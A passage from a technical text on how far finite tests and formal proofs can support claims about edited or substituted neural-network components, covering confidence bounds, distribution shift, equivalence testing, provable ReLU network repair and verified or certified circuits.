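If the rows hold the model's knowledge about each token, swapping two rows should swap that knowledge. Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the model a text containing "Country: Spain" and made the layers look up the rows for "Germany" instead. The text stayed the same, but the model wrote about Berlin instead of Madrid. Training had not rewarded this swap, so the result supports their view that the rows hold much of the model's knowledge about a country.

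The swap has little effect on unrelated text because the model looks up the row for "Spain" only when that token appears. We therefore know without measuring that even a permanent swap would not change how the model processes text without the token. But this doesn't establish how the swap affects texts that do mention Spain, and the Madrid example shows only that the swap worked in one case, with no count of what else changed.

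Whether the swap is specific also depends on the claim. A changed answer about Spain's language is a success if the swap is meant to make the model treat Spain as Germany, but an unwanted side effect if it is meant to change only the capital. A tester would need to ask about Spain's other properties, and also compare the original and edited models on texts that mention Spain only in passing, such as a recipe or a football report.

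## What a finite test set can bound

Every test described so far uses a sample of inputs, but the claim it supports covers many more. Suppose a researcher runs the code model with the bracket program on 3,000 pieces of Java code and finds no disagreement with the original model. The program may still fail on other code. But if the researcher drew the 3,000 pieces at random from the domain named in the claim, they can calculate how often the program could fail there.

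For this calculation, an input is a *failure* if the change in the model's output exceeds a tolerance that the researcher fixed before testing. For the bracket program, an input could be a piece of code that ends just before a closing bracket, and a failure could be any change in the model's top token. The *failure rate* $p$ is the probability that a randomly drawn input is a failure, so it depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the program.

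### No failures in n tests

If the failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, all $n$ of them come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1\%$ and $n=3{,}000$, that is just under 5%, and a higher failure rate makes a clean result even less likely. After a clean result, the researcher can therefore rule out every $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 0.05. This leaves

$$p \;\le\; 1-0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

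The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%.

The 95% confidence is a property of the method. Whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5% of random test sets will give a bound below it. The probability that this particular program fails on less than 0.1% of inputs need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

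Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Random testing is a poor way to rule out very rare failures, because the number of clean tests needed rises from 299 for a bound of 1% to 2,995 for 0.1% and almost 30,000 for 0.01%.

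### A few failures

A single failure doesn't make the test useless. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound after $k$ failures is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

For $k=0$, this is the earlier formula. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and five failures raise it to 0.35%, about twice the observed rate of 0.17%.

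A two-sided interval also gives a lower limit. Kaur calculates such an interval from the published safety results of Anthropic's language model Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound. With zero failures in 520 tests, the two-sided interval in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) has an upper end of 0.71%, while the one-sided bound is 0.57%. Nazeri and colleagues sample many responses to one fixed prompt, so their interval covers the randomness in the model's answers to that prompt, but not other prompts.

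The usual error bars don't work when there are no failures. The standard error of a success rate $s$ over $n$ tests is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is zero when every test succeeds, regardless of $n$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for small test sets and describes Clopper–Pearson intervals as exact, though often wider than necessary.

### Averages and rare damage

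Many studies report an average change instead of a failure rate, and an average can hide rare but severe damage. Suppose a substitute causes a KL divergence of 0.002 nats on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and 8 nats on the other one, where it ruins the answer. Its mean is 0.01 nats, the same as for a substitute that causes 0.01 nats on every input and may never change an answer noticeably. A sample of 500 inputs will miss all the bad ones 61% of the time, and the measured mean will then be 0.002 nats.

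The largest value in the sample is more informative about rare damage. Let $q$ be the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence, the value exceeded on only 0.1% of inputs. The chance that none of 2,995 independent inputs has a KL divergence above $q$ is $0.999^{2995}$, which is just below 5%. The largest of the 2,995 values is therefore above $q$ with 95% confidence.

If the largest value in the sample is 3.1 nats, the researcher can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs exceed 3.1 nats. The researcher doesn't need to fix a tolerance in advance, because the argument holds for whatever maximum the sample produces. It works for any distribution of values but doesn't limit how large the worst 0.1% can be. Using the second-largest value instead prevents one extreme input from determining the result, but requires about 4,740 inputs for the same guarantee.

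### Why the mean KL divergence needs an extra assumption

A test sample alone cannot give an upper bound on the mean KL divergence, because KL divergence grows without limit as the changed model's probability for a token approaches zero while the original's stays fixed. For example, one changed model might match the original on every input, while another differs on one input in a million, where the KL divergence is 100,000 nats. The means are 0 and 0.1 nats, but a test on 3,000 inputs gives identical results for the two models 99.7% of the time. Replacing 100,000 with a larger number makes the second mean as large as we like without changing that percentage.

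Real models don't produce probabilities of exactly zero, so a researcher could try to prove a limit on the KL divergence from the possible range of the model's scores. But the limit has to be fairly small to help. For independent values between 0 and $c$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows with 95% confidence that the true mean is at most

$$\text{observed mean} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}} .$$

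With 3,000 inputs, the added margin is about $0.022c$. If the proven limit $c$ is 100 nats, the margin is 2.2 nats, which is far too wide to support a claim of small damage.

*Clipping* replaces every value above a chosen $c$ with $c$. With $c=5$, the margin is 0.11 nats, but the bound applies to the mean of the clipped values and does not show how far the worst values exceed 5. The researcher should therefore also report how many inputs had values above $c$.

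Total variation distance is at most 1, so its mean has a margin of 0.022 without any clipping. But it stays small even when an unlikely token loses almost all its probability. If the original model gives a token a probability of 1% and the changed model gives it almost none, spreading the 1% over other tokens, the distance is only about 0.01. That may be acceptable for everyday predictions, but not if the token begins a rare and important warning.

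### Using the bound on another distribution

A researcher who tested on one collection of Java code may want to know how often the program fails on another. Let $P$ be the test distribution, $P'$ the new one, and $p$ and $p'$ the failure rates on each. There are two simple bounds:

$$p' \le p + d(P,P') \qquad\text{and}\qquad p' \le r\,p .$$

Here $d(P,P')$ is the total variation distance between the input distributions $P$ and $P'$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs, including the set of failures. The *density ratio* $r$ is the largest factor by which any input is more likely under $P'$ than under $P$. If no input becomes more than 50 times as likely, a failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 5%.

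Either bound can be the tighter one. Suppose functions nested three deep make up 1% of the test distribution and 50% of the new one, and the code at each depth is distributed the same way in both. The largest density ratio is then 50, and the total variation distance is 0.49. If a program's failure rate is 0.1% on the test distribution, the ratio bound limits its failure rate on the new one to 5%, while the distance bound limits it only to 49.1%, which is too loose to be useful. A program that fails on 10% of functions nested three deep and on no others has that 0.1% failure rate on the test distribution and reaches the 5% bound on the new one.

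Suppose 0.5% of the new distribution's inputs are of a kind the test distribution never produces, and the rest follow the test distribution. The density ratio is infinite, but the distance is only 0.005, so the failure rate is at most 0.6%.

If all the new inputs are of an untested kind, neither bound helps. Kaur points out that a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures under another distribution unless something is known about how the two distributions are related. All the failures could be on inputs that are very rare in the test distribution but make up almost all of the new one. This happens with the bracket program that stores only three open brackets if the test code has shallow nesting and the new code is deeply nested.

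*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a limit can fail on new data. Its method lets a model answer only when its stated confidence is above a threshold, chosen so that at most 20% of those answers are wrong. The thresholds were chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, and then tested on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The error rate there was 30.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6% for Llama3.1-8B.

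For text, both $d$ and $r$ are hard to know. Almost every long text occurs only once, so two samples from the same distribution have hardly any texts in common, and comparing them directly makes them look as if they came from completely different distributions. Training a classifier to tell apart texts from two distributions gives only a lower bound on the distance, since a better classifier might find differences the first one missed.

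The density ratio is even harder to estimate, because it is a maximum over texts, most of which appear in neither sample. Language models can estimate how likely a text is, but small errors multiply across tokens, so an error of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 145 over 500 tokens.

Similarity scores can't replace $d$ or $r$ in the bounds either. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to real user queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but a similarity measure may miss the property that causes failures, such as nesting depth. If the researcher knows that nesting depth matters, it is better to test each depth separately and weight the results by the proportion of each depth in the new code.

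### Counting tokens as independent tests

All these bounds assume independent tests, but tokens from the same document are usually not independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean results come from 100 positions in each of 30 Java functions. If the program is either right throughout a function or wrong throughout it, the researcher has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

The dependence is usually weaker than that, but it can still matter a lot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Paraphrases of an edited fact cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with it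 by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is the total number of tests divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of tests per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 25 positions per function and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 positions are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this estimate into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a real count of independent trials. One exact alternative is to draw the functions independently and count a function as a failure if the program fails anywhere in it.

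The claim also has to use the same unit as the count. In the Claude 2 example, the testers sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts but counted the 4 failures by prompt. Users receive responses, and the results don't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Similarly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ranked a million input pairs built from 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements, so the largest value among the pairs isn't the maximum of a million independent draws.

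### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Another common mistake is to conclude that two models are equivalent because a test finds no statistically significant difference in their accuracy. A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. Very large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter becomes statistically significant.

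An *equivalence test* asks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends the method known as two one-sided tests:

1. Before testing, declare a margin $m$, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy.
2. Run both models on the same questions and record where exactly one of them is right.
3. Test whether the data rule out a loss of $m$ or more, then whether they rule out a gain of $m$ or more, each at the 5% level.
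4. Conclude that the models are equivalent within $m$ only if the data rule out both. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-m$ and $+m$.

If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n=\left(\frac{2.93}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

questions, where $p_d$ is the share on which exactly one model is right. Halving the margin therefore makes the test four times as large. Singh's example compares two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but $p_d$ was 17.66%, so a margin of 2 points would need about 3,800 problems. Singh's own figure is 2,730, from a formula with 2.49 in place of 2.93. With that many problems, the chance of passing is only about 60%, because both one-sided tests have to succeed.

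Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None had a margin stated in advance. A margin chosen afterwards has a more limited use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data would support, but only to rule out larger effects, not to establish equivalence.

Passing an equivalence test on accuracy is weak evidence that a substitute behaves like the original, because Dutta and colleagues found that gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. In 128 of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, the compressed and original models had the same accuracy but got different questions right. An equivalence test suits a claim such as "the edit leaves general ability within 1 point", but a claim that a substitute reproduces the original's predictions needs a bound on how often the two disagree.

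### Trying many measures and reusing the test set

A researcher who tries many measures will eventually find one that looks good. If a program should fail on all of 20 independent measures but has a 5% chance of passing each by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of measures. With zero failures in 3,000 tests, correcting for 20 measures raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The number of measures has to include any that the researcher tried but didn't report. For the same reason, the software library *evalci* (2026) applies its corrections to every comparison run.

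Reusing a test set while tuning an edit is harder to correct for. Suppose an edit fails on 9 of 3,000 inputs, and the researcher adjusts it until all 9 pass. Zero failures on the same 3,000 inputs no longer supports the 0.1% bound, because the researcher fitted the edit to those inputs, and the new version might simply contain a list of the 9 right answers.

The simplest solution is to tune on one set and test once on another. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) separates its certification data from its training data and adds a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates tested.

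A test set can be reused a limited number of times if the researcher learns very little from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced methods that let an analyst query a test set only through an algorithm that restricts what it reveals. Suppose an assistant keeps the 3,000 inputs secret, reports only whether an edit had zero failures, and stops at the first pass or after ten versions. A researcher who reaches the fourth version has learned only that each of the first three failed at least once. At most ten versions can therefore be tested, and a Bonferroni correction for ten gives a bound of 0.18%.

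If the researcher continues after a pass, many more sequences of answers are possible. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, divide the permitted error among all these sequences. Their procedure returns only the decision to accept or reject. In their experiments, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types, and the same test set was used for all 200 rounds. The share of accepted changes that were not real improvements was 0% with their procedure and up to 20.7% with others.

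The decision to stop testing can also bias the result. A program with a failure rate of 0.2% will eventually pass 2,995 tests in a row if the researcher restarts the count after each failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. It is useful when the known kinds of failure already have a fix, but it assumes that the system stays the same during testing, so if the fix is another edit to the weights, the edited model needs new tests.

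### A certificate for the bracket program

According to *Lumos* (2025), a statistical certificate for a language model rests on a named distribution of prompts, a number of independent draws, a count of successes, and usually a Clopper–Pearson interval. A certificate for a substitute also has to identify the component and any other changes to the network. With invented results, one for the unedited bracket program could look like this:

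| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Component | The program replaces the attention pattern of head 3 in layer 6. |
| Behaviour | The model chooses the next token where the code has a closing bracket. |
| Domain | All such positions in one archive of Java functions nested at most three deep. The program's author never used this archive. |
| Further interventions | None. The rest of the network runs as usual. |
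| Failure | The two models have different top tokens. |
| Claim | The failure rate is at most 2%. |
| Sample | 3,000 positions, drawn at random with replacement from all positions in the domain. |
| Result | 12 failures. The largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions is 0.62. |
| First bound | The failure rate is at most 0.70%. |
| Second bound | At most 0.13% of positions have a distance above 0.62. |
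| Confidence | 95% that both bounds hold. |
| Control | With the head mean-ablated instead, 410 of the same positions fail. |
| History | The researcher fixed the program, the claim and the sample size before drawing the positions, and used them for one test. |

The certificate makes two statements, so each has to hold with 97.5% confidence, which raises the second bound from 0.1% to 0.13%. The first bound is the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses such intervals to sort promises into kept, broken and undetermined. The 2% claim counts as kept because the whole interval is below 2%. With 60 failures, the interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.6%, so the claim would be undetermined.

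Drawing positions with replacement from the whole archive makes the draws independent, even when two come from the same function, but the certificate then covers only that archive. To make a claim about Java code in general, the researcher would have to draw whole projects at random from a much larger population and account for the similarity of code within each project.

The certificate can still support a limited claim about other code. Suppose a company's code differs from the archive only in how common each nesting depth is, and no depth is more than twice as common as in the archive. The failure rate on the company's code is then at most 1.4%, so the 2% claim still holds. If one depth is four times as common, the bound rises to 2.8%, so the company needs its own test. The certificate gives no bound for functions nested four deep.

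## What can be proved about a repaired network or a circuit

A component that passes every test on 3,000 pieces of code could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. A proof can rule out failures throughout a domain because it covers every input in it. So far, researchers have proved such properties mainly for small networks that classify images or advise pilots. The proved properties are often narrower than words like "provable" and "certified" suggest.

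### Why ReLU networks allow proofs

Many of these proofs rely on the *ReLU*, a non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is *active* when the number going into its ReLU is positive. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output changes linearly with its input. The inputs that share one pattern of active neurons form a *linear region*. Together, these regions fill the input space, with flat boundaries between them.

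Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network. For inputs of zero or more, it computes

$$N(x) = -\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1).$$

Between 0 and 1, only the first of these two neurons is active, and the output is $-x$. Between 1 and 2, both are active, and the output is constant at $-1$. To prove that the output lies between $-1$ and 0 for every $x$ from 0 to 2, we only need to check the points 0, 1 and 2, because a linear function on an interval is largest and smallest at the ends. With more inputs, we check the corners of each region instead, so a finite number of checks still covers infinitely many inputs.

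The main obstacle is that the number of regions can grow like $m^n$ for a network with $m$ neurons and an $n$-dimensional set of inputs. Standard transformers don't have such regions, because the softmax in attention is not piecewise linear.

### Repairing listed inputs with a linear program

Suppose a network gives wrong outputs on a list of known inputs, and a researcher wants to correct them by changing one layer. This is hard because each weight affects both the slope of the output and the location of a region boundary. If the weight on $x$ in the second neuron above changes from 1 to 2, the slope changes and the neuron becomes active at 0.5 instead of 1. Because the boundary moves, the output at a given input doesn't change linearly with the weight.

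Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The *value channel* uses that pattern to compute the output, and the researcher changes only the weights in this channel. The regions therefore stay fixed, and the output at any given input is a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the value channel.

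Each requirement therefore becomes a linear inequality. In the tiny network, suppose the output at 0.5 should lie between $-1$ and $-0.8$ (it is $-0.5$), and the output at 1.5 should lie between $-0.2$ and 0 (it is $-1$). If $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the two neurons' weights on $x$, the requirements are

$$-1\le -0.5-0.5a\le -0.8,\qquad -0.2\le -1-1.5a+1.5b\le 0 .$$

Solving a *linear program* gives the smallest total change that satisfies both inequalities, which is $a=0.6$ and $b\approx1.13$. The outputs become exactly $-0.8$ and $-0.2$. If the inequalities have no solution, this proves that no repair of that layer of the value channel can work.

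The guarantee covers only the two listed inputs. This repair moves the output from $-1$ to $-1.6$ just below $x=1$, and to about $-0.47$ just above it. The original network had no such jump; it appears because the second neuron still switches on at 1 but now has a different weight. In the terms used for targeted edits, the method guarantees efficacy on the target set, but specificity still needs testing. The repair makes the smallest possible change to that layer's weights, but not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour.

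For ReLU networks, the method can also repair a whole interval or polygon of inputs by listing the corners of every linear region inside it. For example, the single change $a=-0.2$ keeps the output between $-0.8$ and $-0.4$ for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5.

### What testing found beyond the proofs

In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, on 752 difficult photographs, of which it had classified 18.6% correctly. Their method found a complete repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on one. On about 500 ordinary photographs, repairing the best layer lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning. But they picked the best layer by its results on those same photographs, so 5.3 points is probably somewhat optimistic.

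In another experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits got only 19.5% of fog-covered images right. For each of 100 images, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the correct answer at every point on the line from the clear version to the foggy one. Repairing the second layer guaranteed this. The repair also raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy images to 62.4% and lowered it on clear images by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same lines gives no such guarantee, but with the better of two settings it raised accuracy on the foggy set to 79.5% and lowered it on clear images by 3.2 points.

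The third experiment, on a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, shows the limits of a proof most clearly. The network's input has five dimensions, but computing the linear regions was feasible only in two, so Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that the repaired network obeyed a safety rule only on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. Outside those slices, they tested it on 5,466 inputs for which the original network broke the rule. The repair corrected 5,176 of these but not the other 290. The repaired network also handled correctly another 5,466 inputs that the original had handled correctly, but this result came from testing and is not part of the proof.

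### A patch confined to one region

The repair in the tiny network changed the output well away from the listed inputs. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, avoid this by leaving the original network $f$ unchanged and adding a small second network to its output. Their method, REASSURE, has four steps:

1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input.
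2. Use a linear program to find a linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the output acceptable throughout that region. Among all such corrections, choose one whose largest value is as small as possible.
3. Build a *support network* $g(x)$ that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. A number $\gamma$ sets how steeply it falls.
4. Add the patch
$$h(x)=\max(0,\,p(x)+Kg(x)-K)-\max(0,\,-p(x)+Kg(x)-K),$$
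where $K$ is at least as large as $|p(x)|$ on every allowed input.

Inside the region, $g=1$ and the patch equals $p(x)$. Where $g=0$, both terms are zero and so is the patch.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens in between. Let $f$ be 1 from 0 to 1, rise steadily from 1 to 2 on $[1,2]$, stay at 2 until 3, and then fall. The output must not exceed 1.5 for any $x$ from 0 to 2, so only the region $[1,2]$ needs repair. The constant correction $p=-0.5$ is enough, since it lowers the output there to between 0.5 and 1.5.

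With $K=1$, the patch simplifies to $-\max(0,\,g(x)-0.5)$. At a distance $t$ beyond 2, the support network's output $g(x)$ has fallen to $1-\gamma t$, so the patch is $-(0.5-\gamma t)$, which reaches zero at $t=0.5/\gamma$. If $\gamma=10$, the repaired output is 1.5 at $x=2$, 1.7 at $x=2.02$, and 2, its original value, at $x=2.05$.

Fu and Li prove that two things hold whenever $\gamma$ is large enough:

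- On any linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one, the output stays exactly the same.
- Any neighbouring region that met the requirement before the repair still meets it.

In the example, the part beyond 3 doesn't touch $[1,2]$, so its output is unchanged as long as $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. On the neighbour $[0,1]$, the output still meets the limit of 1.5, but it now drops from 1 to 0.5 between 0.95 and 1. The theorem guarantees only that a correct neighbour still meets the requirement, not that its output is unchanged. The requirement doesn't apply beyond 2, so the guarantee for neighbours is of no use on $[2,3]$.

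The drop near 1 was avoidable. The correction $p(x)=-(x-1)/2$ also has a largest absolute value of 0.5 on $[1,2]$, but it is zero at 1 and would leave the network unchanged on $[0,1]$. The linear program may return either correction because it minimises only the largest change.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large $\gamma$ has to be, and Fu and Li leave that to future work. Raising $\gamma$ narrows the affected strip but makes the output steeper there. In the example, the output just beyond 2 rises with a slope of $\gamma$, so two nearly identical inputs can get noticeably different outputs.

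Still, this guarantee of specificity is much stronger than any that comes with an edit to a language model. The proof covers every input outside the repaired region and its neighbours, whereas testing MEMIT can only sample non-target questions.

### What locality costs

Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 10 to 100 test images that it had misread. With 100 repairs, the average change in output over all training and test images was 0.0011, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.0916 for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. Fu and Li's repairs raised accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 98.0% to 99.0%. The 100 repaired images account for that entire gain, so each patch seems to have corrected its own image and practically no others. A repair confined to a tiny region can't be expected to fix similar mistakes elsewhere, whereas the repair for fog, which had no guarantee of locality,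 corrected thousands of images that were not used to make it.

Whole regions matter more when the network has few inputs. On a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs, REASSURE took about 2.5 seconds to repair all 87 regions that broke a safety rule. None of the 79 correct regions that Fu and Li checked became incorrect. The patches added 66 parameters each on average, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that originally had around 3,000.

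Fu and Li built their patches for AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, on the vectors inside a late layer, because patches that started from the image itself would have been too large. The guarantee therefore applies to regions of those vectors, and two photographs with little in common could produce similar vectors. After 50 repairs, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

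### Proving that a circuit agrees with its model

Later work applies proofs to explanations as well as repairs. A circuit can match the full model on every image in a sample but stop matching when the pixels change slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably keep matching under such changes.

*Input robustness* means that the circuit agrees with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Let $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ be the output when only the circuit $C$ runs and every other component has a fixed value, given by $\alpha$. The requirement is

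$$\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } Z,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around chosen images. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which takes a single image and returns both outputs. Verification software then computes how far apart these can be anywhere in $Z$.

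*Patching robustness* concerns the values given to the components outside the circuit. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation each use one value, and resample ablation uses a finite sample. Hadad and colleagues keep the image fixed and require agreement for every value those components can take when the network runs on any input in a continuous region.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, but some definitions of it are stricter than others. One example uses six nodes that compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0. The inputs are 0 or 1, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six nodes with $\oplus$ gives $x_2$, because the two matching pairs cancel and the 0 has no effect.

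- A *quasi-minimal* circuit has at least one node that it can't lose. Nodes 1 to 5 qualify, because removing node 1 changes the output.
- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single node changes the output. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although removing nodes 2 and 3 together would do no harm.
- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of nodes changes the output. Nodes 2 and 4 qualify, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$.
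- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is the smallest of all that work. Here it is node 1 alone.

Node 1 and the pair of nodes 2 and 4 don't overlap, but each reproduces the full output on every possible input. So proving that a circuit matches the model on every input doesn't show how the model computes its answer.

The basic search tries removing one component at a time and keeps each removal if the verifier confirms that the circuit still qualifies. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal if adding components back can never break the agreement. This is not true of the six nodes, because node 1 works alone but not with node 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components back never breaks the agreement when they require both kinds of robustness, under two conditions. The patch values must come from a region at least as wide as the input region, and any mixture of values that the components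 can take must itself be possible.

### Results for verified circuits

Hadad and colleagues used small vision networks from neural network verification competitions. For each dataset, they extracted about 100 circuits by testing agreement on sampled images and about 100 by verification. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
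|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits were robust because the search kept a removal only if the verifier could confirm it. The informative results are that the sampled circuits were rarely robust and that a few extra components were enough to make a circuit robust. The sampled circuits took less than a second each. Some of their failures may not be real disagreements, because verifiers often use approximate bounds and can fail to confirm a property that holds.

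Patching gave similar results. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero-ablation were robust to other patch values, as were 33% to 63% of those found with mean-ablation.

Hadad and colleagues could also show that some circuits were as small as possible. If altering a group of components always breaks the agreement, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that group. No valid circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every such group. In some runs, the basic search found a circuit of exactly that size.

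They say the method is limited mainly by how much computation verification takes, since current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The input regions are also very small compared with what people usually mean by a domain. For example, the region around a photograph of a stop sign contains slightly altered versions of that photograph, but no photograph of a stop sign from another angle.

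### Certifying which components a search selects

The method with the most promising name proves something different again. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, start from the problem that circuit searches are sensitive to their data, so swapping a few examples can produce a different circuit. Their method can be added to any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the search on what remains. Repeat this 1,000 times.
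2. For each component, count the share of runs that included it in the circuit.
3. Include the component if the data show that its true share is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its true share of exclusions is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

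$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the ratio is 5.67, so $r=5$.

The formula holds because, if someone replaces $r$ examples, the random deletion removes all of them in a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of runs. In those runs, the search uses the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. With $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$ and five edits, this limit is $1-0.9^5\approx0.41$, so a component with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54%. A sixth edit could lower its share to 48%, so the majority might flip.

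This proves that the majority stays the same, but the published theorem also claims that a component that passed the threshold will get the same result after up to $r$ edits. A simple case contradicts this. Suppose the search includes a component unless one particular example is in the data. If the dataset doesn't contain that example, the component gets 100% of the votes. After someone adds it, the component gets votes only in the 90% of runs that delete the example. This is below the 95% threshold, so the method abstains and drops the component from the circuit after one edit instead of six. The proof in the paper's appendix supports only the claim about majorities.

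The guarantee is also partly statistical, because Anani and colleagues estimate the unknown true vote shares from the 1,000 runs, with 99.9% confidence for all components together. Estimating the shares makes the method practical for much larger networks than verification can handle. For one category of images, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds with stored intermediate results, compared with 1.0 second for a single run.

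### Accuracy on shifted images and prompts

Anani and colleagues also measured how well the circuits work, which the proof doesn't cover. For each of 100 ImageNet categories, they used 50 photographs to search for a circuit in the image classifier ResNet-101. They then set everything outside the circuit to zero and measured how many photographs of that category the circuit classified correctly. They used $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, which give $r=1$.

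| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet they kept 34% of the components, while the ordinary ones kept 70%.

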